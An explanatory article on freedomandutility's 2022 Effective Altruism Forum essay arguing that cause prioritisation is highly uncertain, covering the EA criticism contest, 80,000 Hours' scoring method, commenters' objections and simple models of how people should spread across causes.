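# "EAs underestimate uncertainty in cause prioritisation": freedomandutility's 2022 essay and the replies to it

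## The essay, its author and the criticism contest

*EAs underestimate uncertainty in cause prioritisation* (2022), by the pseudonymous freedomandutility, is an essay of about 700 words on how the effective altruism movement decides which of the world's problems to work on. It was posted on 23 August 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The author argues that the movement's ranking of problems is very uncertain because it rests on probabilities that come from belief and lack empirical evidence, so committed members should spread their careers over more problems than they do. The essay's score from forum users was +120 on 9 September 2026, and roughly thirty-five posts from the same month scored higher.

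Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most per unit of money or work. Its members are called "EAs". A *cause* is a broad problem, such as global health, factory farming or the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI. *Cause prioritisation* means ranking causes by how much good extra money or work would do in each. This is harder than comparing charities within one cause. Two malaria programmes both aim to prevent deaths, so an analyst can measure both in the same way. Comparing either of them with a campaign against battery cages, or with research on preventing an engineered pandemic, requires weighing children's lives against the suffering of hens or a small chance of a very large disaster.

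80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation named after the number of hours in a typical working life, does much of the public ranking of causes. It publishes a list of the problems it considers most pressing and has published numerical scores for them. The essay mainly criticises these scores.

Two more ideas, existential risk and longtermism, shape that list. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's prospects. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. If future generations count and there could be a great many of them, even a slight cut in the chance of extinction looks enormously valuable, so AI and pandemics rise up the ranking. A week before the essay appeared, the philosopher William MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a book-length case for longtermism that soon became a New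 York Times bestseller.

### The author's record on the forum

freedomandutility lists a single interest on the forum, bioethics, and by 28 December 2025 had written 509 comments there and collected 5,151 points of karma, the forum's running tally of votes. An older version of the profile carried a short bio. In it freedomandutility gave "asymmetric, person-affecting prioritarianism" as the closest label for their ethics, which takes some unpacking. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On a person-affecting view, an act is good or bad through what it does to particular people, so bringing extra happy people into existence is no gain in itself. The asymmetry is that bringing miserable people into existence still counts as a loss. The bio added that the author puts a lower expected value on the future than longtermists do, because the future might go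 badly, and that their politics are closest to "internationalist libertarian socialism".

Someone with those values would probably disagree with a longtermist ranking even if every probability in it were well supported. But the essay's criticism is about evidence and confidence and doesn't draw on those values, so a committed longtermist could accept it.

The essay was one of several posts that freedomandutility wrote on related subjects that August. The day before, they had published "'Existential Risk' is badly named and leads to narrow focus on astronomical waste" (astronomical waste is the loss of all the future lives that extinction would prevent). In another post, they argued that prioritisation should consider whether a project allows ongoing evaluation, as well as its expected value and the quality of the evidence for it. In the comments under the essay, they also pointed readers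 to their earlier post "EA cause areas are just areas where great interventions should be easier to find", which they said was inspired by the philosopher Michael Plant's doctoral thesis. If a cause is a place to look for good projects, as that title suggests, its exact rank matters less.

Elsewhere on the forum, freedomandutility has argued separately that a correct ranking of causes would not stay correct. They expect global health to be pressing almost permanently, but think biosecurity and farmed animal welfare will very likely progress enough within our lifetimes to become less pressing than global health, and that AI safety feasibly could too. They concluded that the movement needs people who are willing to switch causes. In *All of freedomandutility's Comments + Replies*, they later listed ideas for posts they might write, including one against deference in EA, about the difficulty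 of interpreting a consensus in fields where people commonly defer to one another. They also described a habit of mentally rereading every hostile article about the movement as if its subject were "how EA should improve", a fair description of the 2022 essay's stance too.

### The contest

Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) opened the EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest on 1 June with a forum post, *Announcing a contest*. Red-teaming a plan means deliberately attacking it to find its weak points. Lizka Vaintrob worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, Fin Moorhouse at the Future of Humanity Institute and Joshua Monrad at Effective Giving. The prize money came from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund attached to a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Entries closed on 1 September, nine days after the essay appeared. Authors could enter by tagging a forum post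 or filling in a form, and other people could refer work they thought deserved a prize.

The organisers wanted judges to ask how far an entry had changed their mind about something important. A large shift in confidence counted as a change of mind, which suits an essay whose whole message is that readers should be less sure. Vaintrob and colleagues suggested several kinds of entry:

- fact-checking a claim back to its origin
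- investigating a claim from scratch, without trusting other people's judgement
- evaluating an organisation's theory and track record
- collaborating with an opponent to pin down a disagreement
- writing up one's own confusion about some part of EA
- putting an outsider's criticism into its strongest form for EA readers

They also hoped entries would take a critical stance on something that matters, recommend a realistic change, be open about their methods and confidence, engage with existing replies, add something new, and keep to a few arguments. No entry had to do all of this.

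The essay holds up reasonably well on most of these counts. It concentrates on one organisation's published scores and asks that organisation to stress uncertainty more. freedomandutility also acknowledges that the impression of where EAs work came mostly from browsing attendee profiles for one London conference, where people in AI may have been underrepresented. It is harder to call the essay novel. Toby Weed, in one of the most upvoted comments, called the subject "pretty perennial" and listed eight earlier posts on it, some from as far back as 2014, none of which the essay discusses.

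The organisers had also said that the movement was probably overconfident in some areas and too modest in others, and that they wanted well-calibrated beliefs rather than simply more modesty. An entry arguing for more uncertainty therefore had to show that confidence was too high in the area it criticised.

The essay was probably a formal entry in the contest, though its text never mentions the contest. One judge, who read 170 submissions, later listed the trends among them, and one item repeats the essay's title word for word. The judge thought this criticism had always been true and called it "probably the fairest criticism I hear from non-EAs". The judge wrote that most of cause prioritisation is far from obvious and depends on fiddly philosophical questions, and that EAs, apart from a few academics, don't much act as if they knew this.

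That is strong praise for the point, though it came in a list of things that critics keep repeating, some since 2011. The same judge then named favourite entries for changing minds, improving EA, prose and rigour, but did not include the essay. Two other judges posted personal favourites in the comments under the results, and neither list includes it.

The official results don't either. The panel received 341 submissions and gave $120,000 to 31 of them. Three authors took top prizes of $20,000 or $25,000, seven entries won $5,000 each and twenty won $1,000 each. The organisers had offered another $100,000 for work likely to change the movement's course very significantly, but nobody won it. About 60 entries became finalists, but the organisers kept that list private because they hadn't vetted the entries closely enough to promote them, so it is unclear whether the essay was one.

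Not winning is fairly weak evidence about an entry's quality. At least two panelists voted on every entry, and the panel cast nearly 800 votes in all, or about 2.3 per entry, so only two or three people judged a typical losing entry. The panel also left a number of its disagreements unresolved and published no reasons for rejecting any entry.

### Prize-winners on similar ground

The contest's largest award, $25,000, went to another writer on uncertainty, Alex Bates, a health economist who posts as Froolow, for two pieces on how EAs model cost-effectiveness. The first reviewed the model behind the recommendations of GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. Zoe Williams (2022) summarised both this review and freedomandutility's essay in the same digest, *EA and LW Forums Weekly Summary*. She summarised the essay as a general claim, that standard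 rankings are less robust than people think, with one illustration, whereas her summary of the review included errors in particular spreadsheet cells. For example, GiveWell had assumed that each malaria death prevented by one charity, the Malaria Consortium, indirectly prevented another half a death, but it had not given the Against Malaria Foundation the same credit.

Froolow found these errors by rebuilding the whole model, which was what the judges admired most. The rebuild showed him which inputs mattered and let him suggest specific repairs, most importantly a proper analysis of uncertainty, which the model lacked. In the second piece, he argued that EAs in general tend to use their best available numbers without analysing their uncertainty further, whereas health economists have standard tools for tracing how uncertainty in each input affects the result. He also found that settling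 moral disagreements would affect GiveWell's results more than settling factual ones.

The judges had reservations. They weren't convinced that GiveWell's recommendations should change, and some thought Froolow overstated the problem by calling the missing analysis an "extremely severe" error. They also doubted how well the lessons would apply in areas that rely less on measurement.

freedomandutility treats aid work tested by randomised trials as the best-evidenced part of the movement and worries about the other areas that have to be compared with it. Froolow's result adds to that worry, since modellers had skipped the uncertainty analysis even in the best-measured area. But both writers are open to the judges' first reservation, that showing a number is uncertain doesn't yet show that anyone should act differently.

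The essay scored 120 points on the forum and Froolow's second piece scored 127, but the essay is much shorter. The forum estimates that it takes two minutes to read, compared with 37 for Froolow's piece and 38 for the GiveWell review.

The winning entry closest in subject to the essay was Michael Plant's philosophical review of how Open Philanthropy, a large funder of EA work now called Coefficient Giving, chooses between causes. It won an honourable mention and $1,000. The judges liked that Plant identified the funder's implicit assumptions, spelled out their implications and recommended specific alternatives. They faulted him for taking the funder's term "worldview" to mean a set of philosophical assumptions, which is not how the funder describes it. Plant won another $1,000 for a proposal about acting under moral uncertainty, which treats a person's decision as a negotiation between the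 moral theories they find plausible. The judges complained that he took a long time to reach his points and didn't make clear how the proposal differed from older ones. Sam Nolan also won $1,000 for putting explicit ranges on GiveWell's estimate for GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households.

Another honourable mention went to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (2022), which attacked the contest itself. Mowshowitz praised the organisers for paying for public criticism at all, then listed 21 assumptions that he thought they had built into their announcement. He later said his central idea was that EA wants criticism, but in "narrow friendly ways", and discourages real challenges to its core. He thought that winning a minor prize had in a sense proved this, but he doubted that he had changed any minds and said he wouldn't bother writing the piece again. A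 reader disagreed and thought it had held up very well, because the contest had done nothing to prevent the FTX disaster and the top prizes had all gone to long entries. The judges liked the list of assumptions, but found the piece long and a bit convoluted and rejected many of its claims about criticism. They conceded that they all had a conflict of interest in judging it.

If Mowshowitz is right, the contest should have favoured freedomandutility's essay. In it, freedomandutility accepts the movement's aim of doing the most good and the idea that causes can be ranked, and asks only that people be less certain of the ranking. Being short did not make the essay ineligible either. When a reader asked whether lower-effort entries would count, a reply under the announcement said that very short ones did.

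## Why the essay calls the ranking of causes uncertain

The scores that freedomandutility criticises come from a method that 80,000 Hours explains in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. The aim is to estimate how much good one more person, or one more dollar, would do on a given problem. That is very hard to estimate directly, so 80,000 Hours splits it into three factors:

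- *Scale* is how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem.
- *Solvability* is the share of the remaining problem that they would solve by doubling the effort on it.
- *Neglectedness* depends on how many people or dollars already go to the problem. The fewer there are, the larger the proportional increase from adding one.

Multiplied together, the factors give back the quantity 80,000 Hours wanted:

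good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share solved) × (share solved ÷ proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort ÷ extra person)

In a hypothetical example, the world loses a million years of healthy life to a problem each year. A thousand people work on it, and doubling their number would solve 1% of it. Adding one person would increase the effort by a thousandth, so it would solve a thousandth of 1% of the problem, saving ten years of healthy life each year.

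Real problems differ so much on these factors that the raw numbers are awkward to use. For example, 80,000 Hours estimates that the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on tackling factory farming. It therefore scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, and adds the three scores instead of multiplying the factors. The invented problem scores 8 for scale, 4 for solvability and 6 for neglectedness, which add up to 18. A gap of d points between two totals is a ratio of 10^(d/2), so one point is a factor of about 3, three points about 32, four points 100 and six points 1,000.

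Scoring the scale of very different problems also requires deciding how much of one kind of benefit is worth as much as another. 80,000 Hours gives 14 points each to cutting the risk of extinction by 1%, raising world output by $100 trillion a year, and saving a billion years of healthy life a year. It calls these trade-offs extremely uncertain and says its reasons for them are hard to make explicit.

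In the 2016 scores reported in *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, risks from AI ranked first of ten causes and looked over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, which ranked last. In *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, 80000_Hours (2017) then announced a rewritten method, which turned solvability from a qualitative rating into a percentage. The essay links to example scores from 2017. Sadoff, a student who attacked the ranking in *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, reported scores for AI that 80,000 Hours had published by 2018: 15 out of 16 for scale, 7 out of 10 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability. A solvability score of 4 means that doubling the effort would remove about 1% of the problem. Sadoff thought this a reason to drop AI as a priority, but under this method, solving a tiny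 share of an enormous problem can still score higher than solving a large share of a modest one.

### Beliefs as inputs

freedomandutility argues that probabilities based on belief are open to irrationality as well as ordinary error, and that a total built from them can't be more reliable than the probabilities themselves. freedomandutility expects that 80,000 Hours staff would agree very little if asked separately for some of these probabilities. The essay also quotes the organisation's own warning that some scores could easily be wrong by "a couple of points".

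The argument applies to some factors more than others. Analysts can often count spending, and on a logarithmic scale even a large miscount changes the score only a little. In *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024), 80,000 Hours noted that the estimate of annual climate finance had nearly doubled, from $640 billion to $1.265 trillion. That changes a neglectedness score by only about 0.6 points.

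But some counts are much less certain than that. In the profile *Land use reform*, about loosening the rules against dense housing, 80,000 Hours estimates that at least $100 million a year goes into trying to allow more building in key American cities, but in the footnote to that estimate it gives the figure as over $10 million. Both statements could be true, but the method would give a neglectedness score of 6 for the first and 8 for the second, which is already a two-point difference on the factor that ought to be easiest to measure.

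80,000 Hours says solvability is usually the hardest factor to score because it requires predicting the future. Past results offer some guidance for malaria or HIV, but where progress depends on new techniques, the scores usually come from judgement calls, ideally informed by a survey of experts. So freedomandutility's description is accurate for the solvability of speculative problems and for the exchange rates within scale, but too sweeping for the rest.

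A problem's score also depends on how the scorer defines it, a difficulty the essay leaves out. "Combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health", since malaria is an especially promising part of global health, and 80,000 Hours admits that a motivated person could move a problem up or down the ranking by redefining it. 80,000 Hours has also changed which kinds of problem it ranks. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), it removed "meta" problems, such as building effective altruism, partly because they were hard to compare with ordinary problems.

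### Why EAs might not notice

freedomandutility also suggests why members of the movement might miss all this. Many of them arrive through aid work tested by randomised trials, and may then assume that the comparison between causes is equally well supported. The essay offers no evidence that newcomers really form this impression, though it is plausible, and 80,000 Hours followed a similar route itself. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the organisation recalls starting from global poverty in 2009, impressed by proven ways of helping that even hardened aid sceptics endorse. It then began to look for problems that were bigger and more neglected.

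*We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization*, published later by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, makes a related point about double standards. It argues that EAs are very sceptical of a single randomised trial and want corroboration before they accept its conclusion, yet the philosophical and empirical foundations of cause prioritisation are generally less robust than quantitative studies of that kind.

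### A hundred timelines

In a thought experiment, freedomandutility asks readers to imagine 100 timelines in which effective altruism emerged, and to guess how consistent its priorities would be across them. If the rankings would vary a lot, accidents of history probably shaped the actual ranking. Toby Weed liked the idea and suggested that the movement may be stuck at something like a local maximum, a set of priorities that looks better than any small change to it but isn't the best available.

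freedomandutility names three kinds of accident. A strong early advocate for a cause may have left it larger today than it should be (a founder effect). Culture may create blind spots, since by the essay's figure 69% of EAs live in just five countries: the US, the UK, Germany, Australia and Canada. And stated priorities differ by gender. In the comments, freedomandutility says that the 2020 EA Survey, a survey of the movement's members, shows men less likely than women to prioritise near-term causes. They conclude that a movement that was 75% female instead of 75% male would spread its careers differently, which they take to indicate an error in the model.

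That last step isn't fully justified, because people might agree on every fact about a cause and still differ on how much weight present suffering deserves. Thomas Kwa, a forum user who wrote the most detailed criticism of the essay's reasoning, allowed for this when he separated mistakes in thinking from differences in values. Differences in values should still make a thoughtful person less sure of the ranking, but better estimates wouldn't remove them.

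Another commenter, Joseph Bloom, asked which causes ranked lower because of these biases. freedomandutility answered that a movement with more Hindu or Buddhist influence might value animal welfare more, and a movement with more members from less democratic countries might do more to promote liberal democracy. They also thought a movement that began in Japan might put more value on balance and harmony, but conceded that they couldn't say how this would change its priorities. Bloom asked how they could then know there would be an effect, and the thread ends there. The animal welfare example is the most useful because it at least gives a direction for the change in priorities.

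Kwa found the thought experiment useful but took a different lesson from it. He thought the movement would fail to take AI risk seriously in many of the timelines, and he counted that as a loss. He argued that a movement needs enough utilitarian philosophers or animal rights activists to introduce the idea of animal welfare before it can rank highly, but that the outcome then depends on how well people reason, and a good movement can correct for some of its founders' biases. So if priorities varied across the 100 timelines, that would mean many of the movements had gone wrong somewhere, but to doubt ours in particular we would also need some reason to think its members reasoned no better than the others. The essay suggests a few such reasons but doesn't measure any of them.

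### How much error it takes to change the order

Suppose, for illustration, that each factor score has a random error that follows a bell curve, and that the six errors involved in comparing two problems are independent. If each error has a standard deviation of one point, the gap between the two totals has a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.4 points. The table gives the chance that the problem with the lower score is actually more pressing. In the middle row, "a couple of points" refers to the totals, and in the bottom row it refers to each factor.

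| Typical error | Three-point lead is wrong | Four-point lead is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One point on each factor | 11% | 5% |
| Two points on each total | 14% | 8% |
| Two points on each factor | 27% | 21% |

80,000 Hours has "a reasonable level of confidence" that the higher-scoring problem is the more effective one to work on when the scores differ by four points or more. It treats a difference of three points or fewer as more of a close call. This rule is, if anything, cautious with one-point errors, but with two-point errors on every factor, a four-point lead is wrong about one time in five, which makes "reasonable" seem too strong.

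Real errors won't all be independent. If 80,000 Hours overrates the solvability of every problem equally, the order doesn't change. If it has misjudged the exchange rate between extinction risk and healthy years of life by a factor of 100, every problem scored on extinction risk moves four points relative to every problem scored on health. That could change how problems in one group rank against those in the other, but not the order within each group.

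freedomandutility gave two examples of what an error of a couple of points could do: land use reform could easily be more pressing than biosecurity, and factory farming could easily be level with AI. Kwa noted that land use reform and biosecurity were three points apart overall, so by 80,000 Hours' own rule their order was already a close call. (The essay had originally said "more important". Kwa objected that the two were six points apart on scale alone, a factor of a thousand, and freedomandutility corrected the word to "pressing".)

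The factory farming example is weaker. A forum user, OmariZi, asked why 80,000 Hours ranked AI so far above factory farming. Someone named Ben replied for the organisation that the two scored similarly on neglectedness and solvability, but that the scale of AI was 100 to 1,000 times larger, which is a gap of four to six points. To close even a four-point gap, AI's scale score would have to be two points too high and factory farming's two points too low, or there would have to be several smaller errors that all favoured AI. That could happen, but "easily" is too strong.

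Later revisions give a rough idea of which parts of the ranking were fragile. OmariZi found nuclear security listed as the second-highest priority, with factory farming lower down. In 2024, 80,000 Hours judged factory farming roughly on par with smaller existential risks such as nuclear weapons, and moved climate change out of its top category. It has kept AI and catastrophic pandemics among its top issues since 2016. The middle of the list has moved about as much as you would expect from freedomandutility's argument, but the top has moved much less.

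### Kwa's objections

Kwa mostly agreed with the essay but thought that its summary drew an invalid inference. Anyone who has to act under uncertainty must put probabilities on some things that nobody has measured, and those probabilities may be imprecise without being overconfident. Kwa argued that a critic has to find a bias toward overconfidence to show that 80,000 Hours is too sure of its top causes.

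He added that a general rule of discounting models' results would have no stopping point. Suppose a reader gives a model an 80% chance of being right and spreads the other 20% over random alternatives. The result is a new model, which the next reader can discount in the same way. After ten rounds the original model has about 11% of the weight, and eventually every possibility is equally likely.

freedomandutility replied that they weren't sure they needed to show a direction. 80,000 Hours had ranked problems by single numbers, the ranges around those numbers should be very wide, and many of the ranges presumably overlap, so a better model could easily produce a different order. Kwa agreed that people should take this possibility more seriously. A week later freedomandutility restated the claim. They weren't asking individuals to be less certain than 80,000 Hours' model, only to pay more attention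 to the wide ranges around its scores and to keep wide ranges in their own thinking.

The restatement avoids the endless discounting, because readers now allow for the uncertainty only once. freedomandutility is also right that errors in no particular direction are enough to make an exact order doubtful, as the table illustrates. But the restated claim is about readers, and whether they are overconfident depends on how sure they already are, which the essay doesn't measure directly.

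Kwa suggested that the method could go wrong if 80,000 Hours used a single best guess for each factor instead of an expected value (the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability). The method would then underrate problems with a small chance of being huge or very easy to solve. He didn't know whether 80,000 Hours had made this mistake.

The effect can be large. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a score is the median of a bell curve with a typical error of two points. The true value is then as likely to be ten times higher than the median as ten times lower, but the high outcomes add far more to the average than the low ones take away. The expected value comes to about 14 times the median, or 2.3 extra points. With a typical error of one point it is only about twice the median. If two problems have the same best guess, then, the one that people understand less gets the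 higher expected value, by a factor of about seven. If both are equally uncertain, the correction is the same and their order stays put. (Two-point errors on all three factors would multiply the median by nearly 3,000, almost all of it from extreme outcomes that nobody should believe in just because a bell curve allows them.)

St Jules (2020), in *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?*, worked through the same problem. He imagined a quantity with a 10% chance of being a billion and a 90% chance of being a million. On 80,000 Hours' scale, averaging the two scores gives 12.6, while scoring the average value gives 16.0, which is 3.4 points higher. St Jules put the gap at about two points because he mixed up natural and base-ten logarithms. He thought EA organisations mostly avoided the mistake of averaging scores, and worried more about individuals who write up causes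 on their own.

At least on paper, 80,000 Hours avoids this issue for solvability by using expected value. It scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it, but gives no equally explicit instruction for scale.

St Jules was more concerned about links between factors, which he said people generally ignore. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be worth 100 units and 1% solvable, or worth 1 unit and fully solvable. Doubling the effort achieves one unit of good in both cases, but multiplying the average scale by the average solvability gives about 25 units, which overstates the problem by 2.8 points. He gave advanced AI as a possible example, because how powerful AI becomes probably affects both the stakes and how hard the problem is to solve. If the factors rise together, multiplying the averages underrates the problem.

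This complicates the essay's message, because taking uncertainty more seriously can move a poorly understood long shot further ahead of other causes instead of narrowing the gap between them.

### How 80,000 Hours has made the ranking since

80,000 Hours has since stopped publishing numerical scores of this kind. In a forum discussion after the essay, its website director explained that the estimates behind the numbers hadn't really been driving the organisation's views, and that the numbers gave a misleading sense of precision. Scale, neglectedness and solvability still shape the list substantially. The director surveys staff and outside advisers for their personal rankings, and staff discuss the list at length. The director then decides how to combine all of this, without a vote or a formula.

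The current list involves no arithmetic, so a critique of the 2017 scores has fairly little bearing on how it is produced. The charge that the ranking rests on belief applies at least as well as before, since the list is now openly based on people's judgements. Readers could use the surveys to test freedomandutility's prediction that staff would disagree with one another, but 80,000 Hours doesn't publish them.

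The director also starts from the previous list and adjusts it, and names three people whose views informed the earlier lists, including Benjamin Todd, one of the organisation's founders. A founder effect can persist this way. The top of the list has been steady since 2016, but this is weaker evidence for the ranking than it would be if someone had ranked the problems afresh each time.

80,000 Hours itself now says it is "pretty sure" its exact order is wrong in at least some ways. Since April 2025 it has focused on advanced AI and no longer actively investigates unrelated problems, so it expects its views on those to go out of date.

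## Whether uncertainty should spread people across more causes

freedomandutility asks for two changes: 80,000 Hours should emphasise uncertainty more, and the movement as a whole should be more conscious of it. They expect that careers would then span more causes. In the comments they got more specific. Individual EAs should spend more time thinking about causes for themselves and give more weight to personal fit, meaning how well their skills and motivation suit a line of work. More of them should work on less popular causes, such as climate change, supervolcanoes, democracy and institutional decision-making. freedomandutility didn't have in mind any cause that EAs ignore entirely, and said they were guessing, without data, that too few worked on supervolcanoes.

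Several commenters doubted that any of this follows, even if the ranking is as uncertain as freedomandutility thinks.

### Where EAs were working

In the attendee profiles for EA Global London 2022, freedomandutility saw people concentrated in movement building, aid work tested by randomised trials, animal welfare and biosecurity. The 2019 EA Survey, which asked people what problems they were working on, provided somewhat better but older data. Benjamin Todd's 80,000 Hours article *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) gives the answers of the most engaged respondents. People could name several problems, so Todd rescaled the answers to add up to roughly 100%.

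| Problem | Share of the most engaged EAs, 2019 |
|---|---|
| AI | 18% |
| Movement building | 15% |
| Rationality | 12% |
| Other near-term work (climate change, mental health) | 12% |
| Cause prioritisation | 10% |
| Other global catastrophic risks | 10% |
| Animal welfare | 10% |
| Global poverty | 6% |
| Biosecurity | 4% |
| Other | 4% |

The four areas that freedomandutility noticed add up to only 35% here. AI is the largest area, with less than a fifth of the people. But the categories are broad enough to hide gaps. Supervolcano research, for example, would presumably fall under other catastrophic risks, along with nuclear war.

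Todd did find one large gap that matches freedomandutility's suggestions. Attendees at a 2020 meeting of EA leaders wanted about 9% of the movement's money and labour to go to broad longtermist work, which includes improving institutional decision-making. Todd put the actual share at 1%. But they also wanted AI's share to rise from 13% to 28%, so they weren't asking for an even spread.

The 2020 survey left out the question about current work, and the later survey reports on causes measure people's preferences. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*, used a supplementary survey to ask about 600 respondents how they would divide the movement's resources. On average, respondents gave 30% to global health and development, 23% to AI, 19% to farmed animals and 16% to other existential risks. To compare these preferences with the actual allocation, Elsey and Moss still had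 to use Todd's estimates for 2019. Pedersen and Moss, in *EA Survey 2024: Cause Prioritization*, found a similar balance between broader groups of causes: about 37% for near-term work on humans, 35% for longtermist work and 24% for near-term work on animals.

Most respondents to the supplementary survey already wanted the movement to back several causes at once, whatever they chose for their own careers. Elsey and Moss estimate that, for each cause except wild animal welfare, at most about 10% of people would give it nothing. So the average isn't spread across causes just because each person wanted to put everything into one cause and they disagreed about which.

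Data on those careers is still hard to find. In the comments on *A quick poll of 105 people at EAG on Friday evening*, someone asked whether there was a fuller survey of the causes EAs work in. One person replied that they didn't know. Someone also suggested counting profiles on Swapcard, the conference app that freedomandutility had browsed.

### Herding and personal fit

Karthik Tadepalli, who had been planning to write the same post, explained how people who want a spread across causes could still fail to produce one. Suppose everyone's best guess about where people should work is 30% AI, 20% each for biosecurity, animal welfare and global development, and 10% something else. Tadepalli thought the ideal distribution of careers would then have the same proportions. But each person can choose only one career, so everyone who tries to do the most good chooses AI, which he called herding.

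He thought personal fit was the main force against it, since people pick the path where they would achieve most. Personal fit only helps if their aptitudes vary. If a movement mainly attracts programmers, too many people will go into AI, however carefully each of them considers fit.

The scoring method that freedomandutility criticises already gives personal fit a lot of weight. 80,000 Hours suggests adding up to four points for fit, on the same logarithmic scale as the problem scores: four for someone who could become a world leader in the field, two for a reasonable fit, and none for someone with no motivation or relevant skills. In the 2017 scores, land use reform was three points behind biosecurity. Someone who scores four on fit for land use reform and two for biosecurity should still choose biosecurity, which leads by one point. If they score zero on fit for biosecurity, land use reform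 leads by one point. So fit can reverse a fairly large gap between problems, but only for people who fit one problem much better than the other.

Michel Justen, who had been giving career advice, went further and recommended that people start from their aptitudes, by identifying things they could excel at and then testing them. He preferred this advice because it holds up better when the ranking of causes is uncertain. Another commenter, who advises students and recent graduates, agreed. Someone who turns out to be good at running organisations can use that skill in many causes and put off choosing between them. But people eventually have to choose, and if they all consult the same ranking, Tadepalli's problem comes back.

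### The missing step

Joseph Bloom had a strong intuition that more uncertainty would not widen the range of careers people choose. If everyone is 99% sure that one cause is the most important, they will all work on it, and they will still do so if their confidence drops to 95%. Bloom added that even a central body assigning people to causes wouldn't necessarily send 1% of them to a cause with a 1% chance of being the most important.

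calebp, another commenter, thought that freedomandutility had mostly assumed the link between uncertainty and diversity, and wanted to see a model of it. How much uncertainty does the current spread of careers imply, and is that less than people ought to have? calebp also asked for a specific cause that EAs were missing because of a specific misjudgement. freedomandutility answered with the list of less popular causes, but didn't supply the model.

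Vasco Grilo liked the post but still thought people should maximise expected value. In his view, they should stop deliberating when further thought is unlikely to change their answer, which can happen long before they are certain.

Charlotte, who commented two weeks after the essay appeared, looked for premises that would make the conclusion follow. The first is risk aversion about making a difference, meaning that the movement might prefer to do some good in most of the ways the world could turn out, even if it does less good on average. Charlotte had collected the arguments against this view in an earlier post. The second is that greater uncertainty makes the movement more likely to change its mind in two or ten years, when it would help to have members already working in the new top cause. She didn't think this worked either. People who are more uncertain now may also be more uncertain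 later, and if research could settle the question, that is a reason for people to go into priorities research.

### When a spread does the most good

Spreading people across causes can be the best choice even without either of Charlotte's premises if there are diminishing returns, meaning that each extra person on a problem tends to achieve less than the one before, as a small model shows.

Suppose N people divide themselves among several causes, with x_i people on cause i. Let the weight w_i be the expected good of effort on cause i, which is the chance that the effort succeeds multiplied by the good that success would do.

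If returns are linear, the total good is the sum of w_i x_i, so everyone should join the cause with the largest weight, however small its lead. With Tadepalli's percentages as weights, 100 people working on AI produce 30 units of good, while his proportional split of the same 100 people produces 22.

If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of effort adds the same amount of good, and the total is the sum of w_i ln(x_i). One more person on cause i adds about w_i/x_i. At the best split this figure is the same for every cause, since otherwise somebody could do more good by moving. The shares are therefore proportional to the weights:

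x_i / N = w_i / (w_1 + w_2 + ...)

| Cause | Chance | Linear returns | Logarithmic returns | Logarithmic, with AI's stakes ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 30% | 100% | 30% | 81% |
| Biosecurity | 20% | 0% | 20% | 5% |
| Animal welfare | 20% | 0% | 20% | 5% |
| Global development | 20% | 0% | 20% | 5% |
| Other | 10% | 0% | 10% | 3% |

So Tadepalli's split is exactly right if returns are logarithmic and the stakes are equal. 80,000 Hours thinks returns to work on a problem "most likely diminish logarithmically", though they might increase at very small scales. In that case, a lone supervolcano researcher could achieve very little.

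This is the step calebp said was missing. Diminishing returns are the reason to spread people across causes, and uncertainty only changes the share each cause should get. Grilo's principle also still holds, because a group that splits this way is maximising expected value. In Bloom's example, with equal stakes, the share of people working on the less likely cause should rise from 1% to 5%, even though no individual's favourite cause has changed.

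Risk aversion leads to the same formula. If returns are linear and only one of the causes will turn out to matter, but the movement values the logarithm of the good it does, the best shares again match the probabilities. Many EAs may be somewhat sympathetic to risk aversion. In the 2022 survey, Elsey and Moss found that 37% endorsed being roughly risk-neutral even at greater risk of having no impact, and 41% did not.

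Very unequal weights justify little spreading across causes. If one cause has 100 times the weight of another, about 99 of every 100 people should work on it. If there is a 10% chance that the two are really equal, the effect depends on which weight is wrong. If the leading cause may be overrated, the other cause's share rises only from 1.0% to 1.1%. If the other cause may be underrated, its share rises to about 10%. freedomandutility doesn't separate these cases, but the chance that neglected causes are underrated supports the essay's conclusion far more than the chance that the leading ones are overrated.

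The model should also count people outside the movement. Say 1,000 EAs are choosing between causes with weights of 30 and 20, and 100 outsiders already work on the first and 10,000 on the second. The second already has more than its ideal share of the combined total, so all 1,000 EAs should join the first. A small movement can therefore be right to concentrate on one neglected cause even when returns diminish. This is a reason not to send many more EAs into a field as well funded as climate change, unless they can find neglected work within it.

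### Why people might still herd

People can spread out without a central planner if they look at where others already work. Suppose they choose one at a time, each picking the cause where they would add the most. What a person adds is the cause's weight divided by the number of people working there, themselves included. With Tadepalli's weights, the first person chooses AI. A second person there would add 0.15, against 0.20 in biosecurity, animal welfare or global development, so the next three people take those. The fifth chooses AI. The next person would add 0.10 in any of the five options, so five more people take one each. The ten are then split 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1, as Tadepalli wanted.

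Herding therefore happens only when people choose at the same time or from old information. A ranking by pressingness should prevent some of it, because a problem's neglectedness score falls as more resources go to it, but some scores on the 2017 list dated from 2016. The correction is also slow, since the field working on a problem four points ahead would have to grow a hundredfold before the problem lost its lead.

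Bloom wondered how the right proportion of people could end up working on rare but possibly important risks without a coordinating body. He suggested checking with organisations such as 80,000 Hours, and asked whether the alternative was to use a random number generator. A random number generator would work fairly well. If 1,000 people each had a 1% chance of being assigned to such a risk, about ten would work on it, give or take three.

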